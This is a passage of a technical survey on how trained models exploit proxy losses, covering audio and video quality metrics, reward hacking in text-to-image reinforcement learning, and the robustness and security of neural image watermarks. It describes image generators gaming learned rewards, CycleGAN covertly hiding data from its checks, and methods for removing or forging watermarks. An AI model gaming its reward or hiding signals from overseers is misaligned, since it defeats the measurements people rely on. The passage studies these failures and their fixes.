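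Twelve audio experts sat in a soundproof booth, heard two versions of a recording at the same loudness and chose the better one. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a strength $p$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The first system, SB-SGMSE+, came in three versions that differed in the weight on PESQ.

| Weight on PESQ | PESQ, matched data | PESQ, EARS-WHAM | SI-SDR, matched data | POLQA, matched data | Bradley–Terry strength |
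|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 19.4 dB | 4.32 | 0.534 |
| Medium (0.0005) | 3.56 | 2.26 | 13.2 dB | 4.40 | 0.371 |
| High (0.001) | 3.73 | 2.32 | 7.7 dB | 4.22 | 0.095 |

Listeners ranked the versions in the reverse of their PESQ order. Under the formula, they would choose the version without a PESQ term over the high-weight version about 85% of the time, and over the medium-weight version about 59% of the time. The high-weight version is therefore a clear case of proxy exploitation. The medium-weight version is a less clear case, since it did about as well as the version without a PESQ term on the matched data and fell behind mainly on EARS-WHAM.

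A common recommendation is to report several metrics instead of one. Here that would have revealed the problem with the high-weight model, which did worse than the other two on most scores apart from PESQ and related metrics. It would have been less useful for the medium-weight model, which ranked first on both test sets under POLQA and under the version of SCOREQ, a learned speech-quality score, that needs no clean original. The model trained without PESQ scored better on SI-SDR, and listeners also preferred it.

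A panel also needs metrics that make different mistakes. Papers on speech enhancement often report three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, alongside PESQ. de Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ, which is used to compute all three, accounts for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance, respectively. A model that exploits PESQ will tend to raise all four scores, and a reader may mistake this for independent confirmation.

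The second system, SEMamba, trained on PESQ through a predictor, a network that learns to reproduce PESQ scores while the enhancement model trains. Adding this loss raised PESQ slightly on the matched data, from 3.35 to 3.42, but lowered it on EARS-WHAM, from 2.21 to 2.16. The predictor had trained only on the smaller, easier collection and failed to generalise to the new recordings. The model trained with the loss raised the real PESQ of the noisy recordings from 1.24 to 2.16, but the predictor's scores rose only from 1.61 to 1.75. The result on EARS-WHAM isn't exploitation of PESQ, because adding the loss lowered PESQ itself. The listeners again preferred the model without the extra loss, by a margin that chance would produce about 3% of the time.

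### VMAF and sharpened video

VMAF, developed by Netflix and the University of Southern California, combines several simpler measures of a video, using weights learned from viewers' ratings. It compares a processed video with the original, and an exact copy scores about 100. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) applied common filters to 618 videos and used a search algorithm to find the settings that raised VMAF most. The most effective filter, which boosts contrast separately in each part of the frame, raised the score by a median of 50% and by as much as 218.8%. Half of the filtered videos therefore scored about 150 or more, far above an exact copy.

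Such scores make no sense as a measure of fidelity, but the default version of VMAF is meant to reward enhancement as well as penalise compression damage. Siniukov and colleagues asked 114 people to compare versions of six videos in pairs. The filters had raised VMAF by 46% on average, yet in direct comparisons people chose the original 58.3% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, but a split that close to even could also mean that viewers saw the change and disagreed about it. Neither reading suggests that quality improved nearly as much as the score.

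One filter, a tone-mapping method that redistributes light and dark, was an exception because viewers rated its output above the original. Its higher VMAF score reflected a real improvement for a streaming service that wants attractive pictures, but a film archive that wants the picture unchanged would have to count the higher score as an error.

The researchers set out to fool VMAF, so their experiment resembles an outside attack. It becomes exploitation if an encoder's developer tunes the same filters to VMAF, believing that this improves the picture. Developers have a considerable incentive to do so. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) describes a test in which VMAF-tuned preprocessing let an encoder use 37.91% fewer bits at the same VMAF score, whereas optimising the encoder's ordinary choices for VMAF saved 4.69%. Equal VMAF scores don't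 guarantee equal quality, so some of the savings may come from making the video look worse.

Netflix responded with VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), a version meant to ignore such filters. Its scores are harder to inflate, but Siniukov and colleagues still raised them by up to 23.6%, and by more than 5% on 15 of 22 videos. *Applicability limitations* also describes a later method that couldn't raise NEG scores on its own, but a different procedure that included ordinary H.264 compression raised both VMAF and NEG scores. A claim that a metric is hard to fool therefore holds only for the kinds of processing people have tried.

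### ProxIQA and predictors that keep learning

VMAF has no usable gradient, so *ProxIQA* (Chen, Bampis and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network to predict VMAF and used its prediction as part of the loss for a neural image codec. At first, the predictor was trained in advance and kept frozen while the codec trained. The codec soon produced pictures with predicted scores close to 100 but much lower true scores. One badly damaged picture had a predicted score of 97.74 and a true VMAF of 5.35.

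The predictor had been trained on images with familiar kinds of damage, such as blur or JPEG artefacts. A codec in training produces different damage, which also changes as training proceeds. The predictor's scores for this unfamiliar damage were little better than guesses, and training pushed the codec towards images that the predictor scored too highly.

Chen and colleagues fixed this by alternating between training the two networks. After each update of the codec, they computed the true VMAF of its latest pictures and used the results to correct the predictor. The predicted scores then closely matched the true ones from early in training. At equal VMAF, the codec needed about 23% fewer bits than the same codec trained on squared error, and the reduction was similar on three image collections.

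This repair stops the codec from exploiting the predictor but doesn't correct VMAF's own errors, so the researchers also ran a viewing study. Forty-one volunteers, most of whom knew something about image processing, compared compressed versions of ten pictures. At the same quality as judged by the volunteers, the codec trained on VMAF used 17.7% fewer bits on average, and between 9% and 32% fewer on individual pictures. Most of the gain was therefore real, though somewhat smaller than VMAF indicated.

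SEMamba's predictor also kept learning during training but still failed on EARS-WHAM. Continued learning corrects a predictor only on the material the model processes in training. Chen and colleagues' training material was varied enough for the gains to carry over to new images.

### CycleGAN's hidden copies

Discriminators keep learning too, but a model can still evade one, as an early case involving CycleGAN shows. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without training on matched pairs. One network turns the photograph into a map, and another turns the map back into a photograph. A discriminator loss trains the first network to make maps that look real. A reconstruction loss compares the final photograph with the original, on the assumption that the second network can only reproduce it if the map shows the right place.

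Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained small features, such as details on a roof, that the map did not show. The network that made the map had hidden them in it as a faint, fine pattern, and the network that reconstructed the photograph had learned to decode the pattern. Adding a little noise to the map spoiled the reconstruction. Training had in effect produced an embedder and an extractor with almost no edit robustness, although nobody had set out to hide a message. The discriminator kept learning throughout training but did not prevent this. The requirement here was an informative map rather than perceptual quality, but the proxy failed in the same way, since the loss fell without the map becoming more informative to a person.

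### Metrics hardened against small changes

Some researchers have tried to make the metrics themselves harder to fool. Most of them have an outside attacker in mind, one who changes a picture slightly to move its score. If a metric has a Lipschitz constant $K$, meaning that its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input, then

$$|s(y+\delta) - s(y)| \le K\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

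With a small $K$, no tiny change $\delta$ can cause a large jump in the score.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied adversarial training to LPIPS, which makes small attacks less effective but proves no such bound. In *LipSim* (2023), the same group built the metric from layers that cannot enlarge a change, so the bound holds by construction. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked on metrics that score a picture without an original. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the score moves by roughly

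$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial y_i}\right|$$

at most, so they added a penalty on that sum of gradients to the metric's training loss.

Hardening a metric tends to reduce its agreement with people on unattacked images. *LipSim*, which was trained to imitate the existing metric DreamSim, matched people's choices between images about ten percentage points less often than DreamSim did. The gradient penalty also reduced agreement with human ratings somewhat. A low $K$ is especially limiting when judging imperceptibility, because a good metric has to react strongly to small but visible changes, such as a faint line across a clear sky.

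Hardening may also do little against proxy exploitation, where the changes are often large. The click in the PESQ experiment changed one sample by several hundred. Even with $K = 0.01$, the bound would let the score move by more than six points on a scale from 1 to 5. The codec in *ProxIQA* likewise produced pictures very different from the predictor's training data. But a bound on small changes makes it harder to gain much from an invisible pattern, so hardened metrics may suit watermarking better than speech enhancement, provided they remain sensitive enough.

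### Image generators and learned rewards

Developers of image generators now often add reinforcement learning after ordinary training. The generator makes several images for the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and an update makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is usually a network trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Since the generator has no original to reproduce, its images must look natural and attractive and follow the prompt.

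In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in this way and compared two reward models trained on the same human choices. During one run, the average reward rose steadily from −0.94 to 5.06. The images' scores from two outside AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, peaked and then fell while the reward was still rising. Late in training, faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, and the images contained more invented details and followed their prompts less closely.

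The two reward models predicted human choices about equally well on a standard benchmark, at 77.6% for DiT-Reward and 76.9% for HPSv3. But training the generator against HPSv3 produced garish colours and contrast, while training it against DiT-Reward produced muted colours and stray faces. GPT-5 rated images from the HPSv3 run 7.18 on average over the 18 checkpoints, slightly below the 7.29 it gave the generator before tuning. Accuracy on a fixed set of pictures is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a generator trains against the reward.

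Stopping training early works as a precaution if there is a better measure than the reward for deciding when to stop. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that it does not fix the underlying fault.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for errors that several rewards share. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as containing an artefact, such as a duplicated limb. HPS, an earlier preference model, scored the clean image higher in only 53% of pairs. MANIQA, a quality score, did so in 39%, which is worse than guessing. Training a generator on such rewards therefore does little to discourage extra limbs.

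Combining HPS with an object detector that checks for the requested items made training more stable, but the artefacts remained. The researchers then built a reward for detecting artefacts, which picked the clean image in 80% of pairs. On the larger of their two generators, training on HPS alone had raised the aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. With the artefact reward added, realism rose to 0.66 and the aesthetic score was 0.58. On the smaller generator, training on HPS alone had improved realism, so it does not always make images less realistic. GPT-4o gave all these scores. The artefact reward is also a proxy, which a generator might learn to exploit with longer training.

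*Pref-GRPO* (2025) rewards an image according to how many of the other images for the same prompt a preference model ranks below it, rather than by its raw score. This keeps training from magnifying meaningless differences between nearly equal scores. It can't help much if the preference model consistently ranks oversaturated images first, because those images still get the highest reward.

The largest test comes from Arena, which runs a public site where people vote between images from two unnamed models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about five million of these votes. They randomly varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise to make the reward depend less on these superficial features, but it was still exploitable. When they tuned a strong generator,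 Ideogram-4, mainly on this reward, with an extra reward for legible text, Gemini chose the tuned version over the original in only 26.6% of comparisons. With PickScore, a public preference model, in place of their reward model, the figure was 33.4%. A second AI judge also chose the original more often in both cases.

Ban and colleagues improved on this by adding checklists. Another model checks, for example, whether each image contains everything the prompt asked for and, where the prompt calls for strictness, whether it contains anything extra. With both checklists, Ideogram-4 beat its original version in 55.3% of comparisons.

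They also inspected 205 failures of another tuned generator, FLUX.2-dev, and found two recurrent exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it turned illustrations into photographs. The researchers wrote a detector for each exploit and used it as a veto. If $z$ is an image's preference reward relative to the average and $v$ is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

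$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If an image has garbled text, a score of $z = 1.4$ becomes 0, while a score of $z = -0.6$ stays the same. An image without garbled text gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. When the researchers instead added the detectors' outputs as a separate reward, the share of comparisons won fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. The vetoes alone did not improve the overall result, since the version without detectors won 64.2%. But the versions with vetoes and without detectors failed on different prompts, and averaging their parameters produced a model that won 66.0%.

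Live human votes support the combined method. On Arena's rating scale, where wins in blind comparisons raise a model's score, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1202 and Ideogram-4 from 1204 to 1224. The Ideogram-4 gain is less certain because its second score has a 13-point margin of error. The votes came from the same site that supplied the training data, and its visitors' tastes may not be typical. People did not vote on the versions tuned without checklists, so the evidence that those versions got worse comes only from AI judges.

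## Training for robustness and security

Robustness losses are proxies too. Engineers can average the loss over many edits or search for the single most damaging one, and a model that does well on average may do very badly in the worst case.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

The average-case loss is the expected message loss over a distribution of edits:

$$L_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim P}\big[L_{\text{message}}(F(T(x_w)),\, m)\big]$$

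Here $F$ is the extractor, $m$ is the message and $T$ is a random edit from the distribution $P$, which might contain equal parts of cropping, blur and JPEG compression. The worst-case loss is the message loss under the most damaging permitted change:

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \max_{\delta\in S} L_{\text{message}}(F(x_w+\delta),\, m)$$

The set $S$ of permitted changes comes from the threat model. It might contain every change of at most two grey levels per pixel.

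Suppose an extractor reads one bit by adding up evidence from 10,000 pixels. Each pixel contributes 1 point towards the right answer, so the total is 10,000, and the extractor reads the bit correctly as long as the total stays above zero. A permitted change can move each pixel's contribution by 2 points in either direction. If the directions are random, most of the moves cancel out and the total typically shifts by about $2\sqrt{10{,}000} = 200$ points, so the average-case error is practically zero. If the same 2-point moves all go against the message, the total falls by 20,000 to −10,000 and the extractor reads the wrong bit.

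An average can also hide a single weakness. If a model recovers every bit after 19 kinds of edit but does no better than chance after a twentieth, its average bit accuracy is still 97.5%, even though an attacker can defeat it with that one edit.

### The attack layer and its cost

An attack layer draws its edits at random, so training with it reduces the average-case loss but doesn't guarantee robustness. A low loss is good evidence that the message survives edits like those in training, but weak evidence that it survives other kinds of edits.

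Strengthening an embedded pattern makes its message easier to recover but lowers picture quality. In *MBRS*, Jia, Fang and Zhang (2021) multiplied the pattern from one trained embedder by different strength factors. At a factor of 0.6, the PSNR was 46.5 dB, and 11.8% of the message bits were wrong after JPEG compression at quality 50. At 1.0, the PSNR fell to 42.0 dB and the error rate to 1.35%. At 2.4, there were no errors, but the PSNR fell to 34.4 dB.

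Training on harsher edits can also increase errors on milder ones. When Jia and colleagues trained on real JPEG at quality 10 instead of 50, with the PSNR held near 39 dB, errors at quality 10 fell from 26% to 15%, but errors at quality 50 rose from 0.03% to 0.19%. They kept the milder setting because few people compress pictures as severely as quality 10.

An attack layer also can't make up for a network that can't put the message in the right place. The original *MBRS* network stored each bit in one small region of the picture, and a severe crop left 46% of bits wrong even though training had included crops. With an extra block that spreads every bit over the whole picture, the error was 4%. Part of that improvement may come from shortening the message from 64 bits to 30.

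### Gradients through JPEG compression

JPEG splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Because of the rounding, a slight change in the input nearly always leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. If training uses real JPEG alone, the embedder learns only from the quality loss and may never embed the message.

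A straight-through estimator runs the real compression but pretends, when it computes gradients, that nothing happened to the picture. Souček and colleagues write it as

$$\tilde{x}_w = x_w + \text{nograd}\big(T(x_w) - x_w\big)$$

where "nograd" means that training treats the bracket as a constant. Suppose rounding turns 12.6 into 13. The extractor receives 13, and the gradient passes back to the embedder unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation for a value of 12.6, but a poor one for a faint mark of 0.3, which rounds to 0. The mark is gone, yet the gradient carries no sign that it has to reach 0.5 to survive.

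Other methods replace JPEG with a smooth imitation. *HiDDeN* used JPEG-Mask, which keeps a fixed set of coarse patterns in each block and deletes the rest. JPEG-SS imitates rounding near zero by cubing values below 0.5, so that 0.3 becomes 0.027. When a distortion has no known formula, a network can be trained to imitate it. *SepMark* (2023) describes a system in which this network is reversible, so it can also undo some of the damage before the extractor reads the message.

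Two-stage training avoids the gradient problem. The embedder and extractor first train together without distortions. Engineers then freeze the embedder and train only the extractor on images with real distortions. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that this works with any distortion, but the embedder never learns to put the message where it will survive.

For each batch, *MBRS* randomly applies real JPEG, simulated JPEG or no edit. The real JPEG batches train the extractor on actual compression artefacts. They give the embedder no message gradient, but its optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients, so the embedder's weights keep moving in the direction set by earlier batches. The table shows the share of message bits that were wrong after real JPEG compression for each kind of training, at a PSNR of about 40 dB.

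| Training method | Errors at quality 90 | Errors at quality 50 | Errors at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated JPEG only | 36.1% | 38.1% | 49.0% |
| Two stages, no edits in the first | 14.2% | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| Two stages, simulated JPEG in the first | 5.5% | 15.9% | 42.3% |
| *MBRS* | 0.0% | 0.08% | 28.5% |

The simulated JPEG contributes less than these results might suggest. In a separate comparison at quality 50, training on unedited, simulated-JPEG and real-JPEG batches gave an error of 0.0040%, and leaving out the simulated JPEG raised it only to 0.0084%. The unedited batches apparently supply enough gradient for the embedder, and the real JPEG provides most of the remaining benefit. *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion* (2023) still uses random mixing, drawing from JPEG-Mask, JPEG-SS and real JPEG.

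### Adversarial training, learned attacks and stability penalties

Adversarial training puts the worst-case loss inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L_{\text{message}}(F(x_w+\delta),\, m) + \lambda L_{\text{quality}}\Big]$$

For each batch, the software searches for a damaging change by taking gradient steps on $\delta$, then updates the networks to withstand it. A ten-step search adds roughly ten forward and backward passes to every update. The search may miss the most damaging change, so a low loss shows only that the model withstands the changes this search finds. Perceptual quality falls because the embedder can usually lower the worst-case loss by making the pattern stronger.

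Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, warn that adversarial training protects only against the attacks considered in training. They cite an attack that removed a watermark trained this way without spoiling the picture. However, they cite *HiDDeN* for adversarial training, and in their own experiments they use the term for an attack layer that adds random noise between the embedder and the extractor, without searching for the worst change. The attack they cite may therefore be better evidence against average-case training than against the min-max procedure above.

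A learned attack network replaces the search. It takes the marked picture and outputs a damaged one, and it is trained to make the extractor fail while the embedder and extractor are trained to succeed. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that one such model did better than *HiDDeN* on edits that neither was trained on, such as changes of hue, saturation and size, but did not beat versions of *HiDDeN* trained and tested on a single edit. This tradeoff is good for a service that can't predict which edits users will make. But the extractor only learns to handle damage that the attack network can produce, and a network that makes small local changes is unlikely to produce rotation.

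A stability penalty discourages the extractor from reacting to small changes, whether or not they cause an error:

$$L_{\text{stability}} = \big\lVert F(x_w+\delta) - F(x_w)\big\rVert^2$$

The change $\delta$ can be random or found by a search. A related method penalises the size of the extractor's gradient, as Liu, Yang and colleagues did for quality metrics. Both take less computation than a long search, but they keep the extractor's output stable only near the training pictures. Too large a penalty also makes the extractor insensitive to the watermark, which is itself a small change, so the embedder has to add a stronger pattern.

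### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can make the system fail. Jiang and colleagues used randomised smoothing to obtain certificates for watermarks. Their detector makes many copies of a picture, adds different Gaussian noise to each and reads the message from every copy. It declares the picture watermarked if the median bit accuracy across the copies reaches a threshold, such as 83%.

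The proof limits how far an attacker can shift that median. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $R$ the limit on the attacker's change, measured by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the median after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the bit accuracies before it:

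$$\Phi(-R/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(R/\sigma)$$

For $R = \sigma$, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If fewer than 16% of a marked picture's noisy copies fall below the threshold, no change of that size can remove the mark. Likewise, no change of that size can forge a mark on an unmarked picture if fewer than 16% of its noisy copies reach the threshold. This holds even if the attacker has copies of the networks and knows the message. Because the detector estimates the percentiles from a sample, the certificate has a 0.1% chance of error in these experiments.

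The certified limits are small. The experiments used pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 noisy copies per picture. With these settings, the largest limit the method can certify works out at about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the picture is about 0.4 of a grey level for each value, far less than the change from a slight rotation.

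More copies would raise the limit a little, but no certificate can exceed the size of the watermark itself, because the detector must not recognise the unmarked original. If it recognises every picture within a distance $R$ of the marked one, the original must be at least $R$ away. A watermark with a PSNR of 40 dB on a picture of this size has a length of about 2.2, and the certificate covers changes of up to about a seventh of that.

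Smoothing also affects quality because the extractor has to read the message through the added noise, which has a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels. Training with similar noise helped considerably. To keep the pictures acceptable, Jiang and colleagues raised the weight on the quality loss from 0.7 to 2, which gave an SSIM of 0.941, against 0.943 for a model trained without noise. Both scores are lower than those of the watermarking models in the earlier comparison, which all reached at least 0.976, though on different pictures. The smoothed detector was more robust to changes its certificate doesn't cover. After JPEG compression at quality 20, it missed almost no marks, while the ordinary detector missed a quarter.

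In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) extended certificates to affine transformations, which include rotation, scaling and shearing. Their detector adds noise to the six numbers that describe such a transformation, and the certificate holds within a bound on changes to those numbers instead of to pixel values. Each certificate covers either pixel changes or transformations, so neither kind covers an attack that combines them.

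### Removal, forgery and detection

A secure watermark has to resist removal, forgery and detection. Detecting a picture's hidden signal without the owner's permission may expose a journalist's source or show an attacker which files to target.

The usual message loss concerns only removal. For a message of $n$ bits, it compares each bit $m_k$ with the extractor's estimate $\tilde{m}_k$, a number between 0 and 1:

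$$L_{\text{message}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[m_k\log\tilde{m}_k + (1-m_k)\log(1-\tilde{m}_k)\big]$$

If the true bit is 1, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30. An embedder could represent each message by its own faint grid and add that grid to every picture that carries the message. The extractor would read the grid perfectly, so the loss would be close to zero, but anyone who collected enough marked pictures might work out the grid and could then recognise it or copy it onto other pictures.

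The formula doesn't account for what an outsider can learn. It also leaves out unmarked pictures, so training never penalises the extractor for accepting a forged mark. Quality losses don't solve these problems, because software can find patterns that people can't see. A discriminator loss helps more, but it hides the pattern from only one network during training, and it did not keep *HiDDeN*'s marks secret from software with access to the trained model.

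Training a watermark to resist removal can make forgery easier. Zhang and colleagues studied the residual, which is the marked picture minus the original. They found that an extractor could read much of the message from the residual alone, and more of it when the model had trained with noise and other edits. They attribute this to the embedder putting more of the message into the picture so that it survives, and to the extractor getting better at reading damaged signals, including a residual copied onto another picture. Smoothing leaked more than ordinary robust training in HiDDeN, but less in StegaStamp, a watermark designed to survive printing and photography.

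Their remedy is a loss that keeps the message readable in the marked picture and unreadable in the residual. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the goal is to maximise

$$I(x_w;\, m) - I(x_w - x;\, m)$$

Training can satisfy both terms at once if the message depends on the pattern and the picture together. Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for whole pictures, so the loss uses the extractor's own estimates. Zhang and colleagues report that forgery succeeds much less often, with no loss of robustness. But the loss is another proxy, because a low value shows only that this extractor can't read the residual, and a different network might still be able to.

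Cryptographic keys traditionally provide secrecy, but they have to protect the pattern as well as the message. Zhang and colleagues point out that using a secret key to compute a different message for each picture doesn't stop forgery and requires the service to store the originals.

### Robust scores without robustness

A model can lower the robustness loss by fitting the simulated edits. In *MBRS*, a network trained only on JPEG-Mask, a simulation of JPEG compression, decoded messages accurately after JPEG-Mask but got 35.65% of bits wrong after real JPEG at quality 50, where guessing would get 50% wrong. Adding unedited batches didn't help, with 36.18% of bits wrong. This is probably because JPEG-Mask leaves some coarse patterns in the image unchanged, whereas real JPEG rounds them. An embedder can therefore hide a message in those patterns that survives the simulation but is so faint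 that real compression erases it. The result meets the conditions for proxy exploitation because the version with real JPEG added serves as the control.

Training with real JPEG compression fixes that fault only for JPEG, so researchers need to test on edits that were absent from training. *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* (2025) removes the attack layer. It uses a small extractor with fixed random parameters, designed to be insensitive to distortion, and adjusts each picture until the extractor reliably outputs the message. The method matched trained systems on the edits used in their training and did better on other edits. This suggests that some of the trained systems' advantage was specific to the edits in their attack layers.

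A model may also appear robust because the attack used to test it gets no usable gradient. Suppose an extractor turns a score $s$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and an attack follows the gradient of the squared error in $p$. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. When $s = 2$, the slope is 0.105 and the attack can proceed. If training multiplies every score by 25, the extractor still gives the same reading for every picture. But $s$ is now 50, and in single precision $p$ rounds to exactly 1. The slope is then zero, so the attack never changes the picture and the test counts it as a failure. The message loss encourages scores to grow in this way, because it keeps falling slightly as correct scores increase.

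Rounding the picture before it reaches the extractor can have the same effect, and random noise inside the detector can make gradients erratic. A few checks expose the problem. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, and raising the limit should never make an attack less successful. If an attacker who can only submit pictures and see the verdict does better than one with full access to the network, the gradients are probably at fault. Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker, as well as one whose search accounted for the smoothing. The attacker without access to the network always succeeded eventually, but needed larger changes against the smoothed detector.

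### ResGuard and the shared pattern

An embedder can also learn to withstand the attack layer by adding nearly the same pattern to every picture. Random edits don't reveal this weakness because they contain no information about the pattern. *ResGuard* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has some originals and their marked versions, as a photographer's clients might. If the pattern is largely the same in every picture, what the attacker learns from one pair helps suppress the mark on other pictures.

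The tests covered five watermarking models, all trained with Gaussian noise in the attack layer. The attacker had a single pair, and every picture carried the same message, as might happen when an owner always uses one identifier.

| Model | Bit accuracy under Gaussian noise | Under the attack | Under the attack, with ResGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 100.0% | 52.2% | 99.6% |
| MBRS | 100.0% | 59.3% | 99.9% |
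| CIN | 100.0% | 61.5% | 99.8% |
| RoSteALS | 99.3% | 63.3% | 99.9% |
| InvisMark | 100.0% | 63.1% | 99.9% |

The attacked pictures looked no worse than the marked ones. Accuracy averaged 59.87% before the change in training and 99.81% after it. When the pictures carried different messages, a single pair still reduced the original models' accuracy to between 72% and 77%. In this case, using more pairs weakened the attack because the message-dependent parts of the pattern cancelled out.

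*ResGuard* changes the training and leaves the networks alone. Its main part is a residual-specificity loss. Let $r_1^a$ be the residual when picture 1 carries message $a$, $r_1^b$ the residual when the same picture carries message $b$, and $r_2^a$ the residual when picture 2 carries message $a$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{specific}} = -\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(r_1^a,\,r_1^b)/\kappa}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(r_1^a,\,r_1^b)/\kappa} + e^{\,\text{sim}(r_1^a,\,r_2^a)/\kappa}}$$

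where "sim" is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones, and $\kappa$ is a constant of 0.1. An embedder that adds one fixed pattern has a similarity near 1 in both comparisons, and its loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the similarity is 0.9 for the same picture and 0.2 for different pictures, the loss is only 0.0009. The embedder therefore has to let the picture, more than the message, determine the shape of the pattern.

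The second part adds a simulation of the attack to the attack layer. The final test used the same attack, so the models may have learned to resist only that attack. Results for each part alone reduce this concern. Accuracy under attack was between 95.9% and 96.9% with only the simulation, and between 95.1% and 97.8% with only the residual-specificity loss, even though training with that loss alone did not include the attack. Making the pattern depend on the picture evidently protects against the attack.

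The new training reduced quality only slightly. PSNR changed by at most 0.25 dB in any of the five models, and LPIPS hardly changed. In a broader test with *MBRS*, accuracy after JPEG compression, noise and blur also stayed above 99%. Wang and colleagues didn't test against an attacker who knows about the new training and tries to learn how the pattern depends on the picture. They measured only removal, so it is unknown whether the patterns became harder to forge or detect.

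### WARP: 32 watermarks and 34 attacks

*ResGuard* concerns one attack, but a service has to expect many. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 attacks. Twenty-six mark a finished picture, and the other six add the mark during generation. The attacks include ordinary distortions, models that clean a picture, models that regenerate it and methods built to remove watermarks. The main tests used 1,000 photographs and 1,000 AI-generated pictures.

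Their main score is the share of marked pictures that the detector recognises when its threshold is set to accept one unmarked picture in 10,000 by chance. At a stricter rate of one in 100 million, a 30-bit message has to be perfect, whereas a 256-bit message can be recognised with only about 68% of its bits correct. *HiDDeN*, which uses 30 bits, recognised 82% of attacked pictures at a false-positive rate of one in ten, but only 1% at one in 100 million. However, a 1,024-bit model called ChunkySeal was no more robust than models with 256 bits, probably because each bit gets a smaller share of the permitted change to the picture.

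Newer trained methods make up most of the frontier between quality and robustness. Robust-Wide, Pixel Seal, MaskWM and InvisMark leave faint marks that survive much better than those of *HiDDeN* or the older methods without neural networks. InvisMark is the least visible method on the frontier, with a PSNR of about 50 dB. StegaStamp is among the most robust, but has the worst PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Abud and colleagues name StegaStamp the strongest method for finished pictures in one comparison and Robust-Wide in another. Both had average error rates between 8% and 11% on five collections of pictures, so the order matters little. Abud and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to stronger edits in training and losses aimed at robustness. Since the methods also differ in architecture and message length, the benchmark can't separate these causes.

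The frontier also depends on how robustness and quality are measured. Its robustness axis is an average over attacks, so ten mild attacks can outweigh one that defeats every method, even though an attacker would choose that one. The quality axis has the faults of whatever measure it uses. For example, one version of *HiDDeN* had a moderate PSNR and SSIM but the lowest score of all on CLIP-IQA, which rates a picture without comparing it to the original.

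Image size also affects the results. Averaged over the methods, the error rate after JPEG compression at quality 50 was 20% for images of 299 × 299 pixels and 7% for those of 2,040 × 1,300. Most extractors shrink a large image before processing it, which averages out fine damage. Tests that use only large images will therefore overstate the robustness that users of small images get.

Many methods that easily withstood noise, compression and moderate crops failed when the image was rotated by 30 degrees. The extractor is built to read the pattern at a certain position, and rotation moves it. Most of the exceptions had a separate way of finding the alignment. For example, *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion* trained its attack layer only on edits that don't change the geometry and used a synchronisation step for alignment. Its resistance to rotation therefore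 comes from the design, not the robustness loss. Pixel Seal partly resisted rotation without such a step.

Regeneration attacks did the most damage to watermarks. They use a generative model to produce a new version of the image, which keeps little of the original watermark pattern. Under the strongest of these attacks, the error rate approached 50% for most methods that watermark finished images. The regenerated images also scored well on measures that don't use the original, so an attacker who only wants an attractive image loses little. LPIPS, which compares the result with the original, showed a large change, which would matter to someone who needs the image itself unaltered. Watermarks added during generation survived much better.

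In repeated embedding, somebody adds a second watermark to a picture that already has one. Most of the methods tolerated a mark from a different method fairly well, but a second mark from the same method usually erased the first. This happens because the message loss trains the embedder to make its new message readable in any picture, including one that already carries a message. With some methods that use secret keys, the first mark survived when the second used a different key. Most neural methods for finished pictures have no key, so anyone who can use the embedder can replace the owner's mark.

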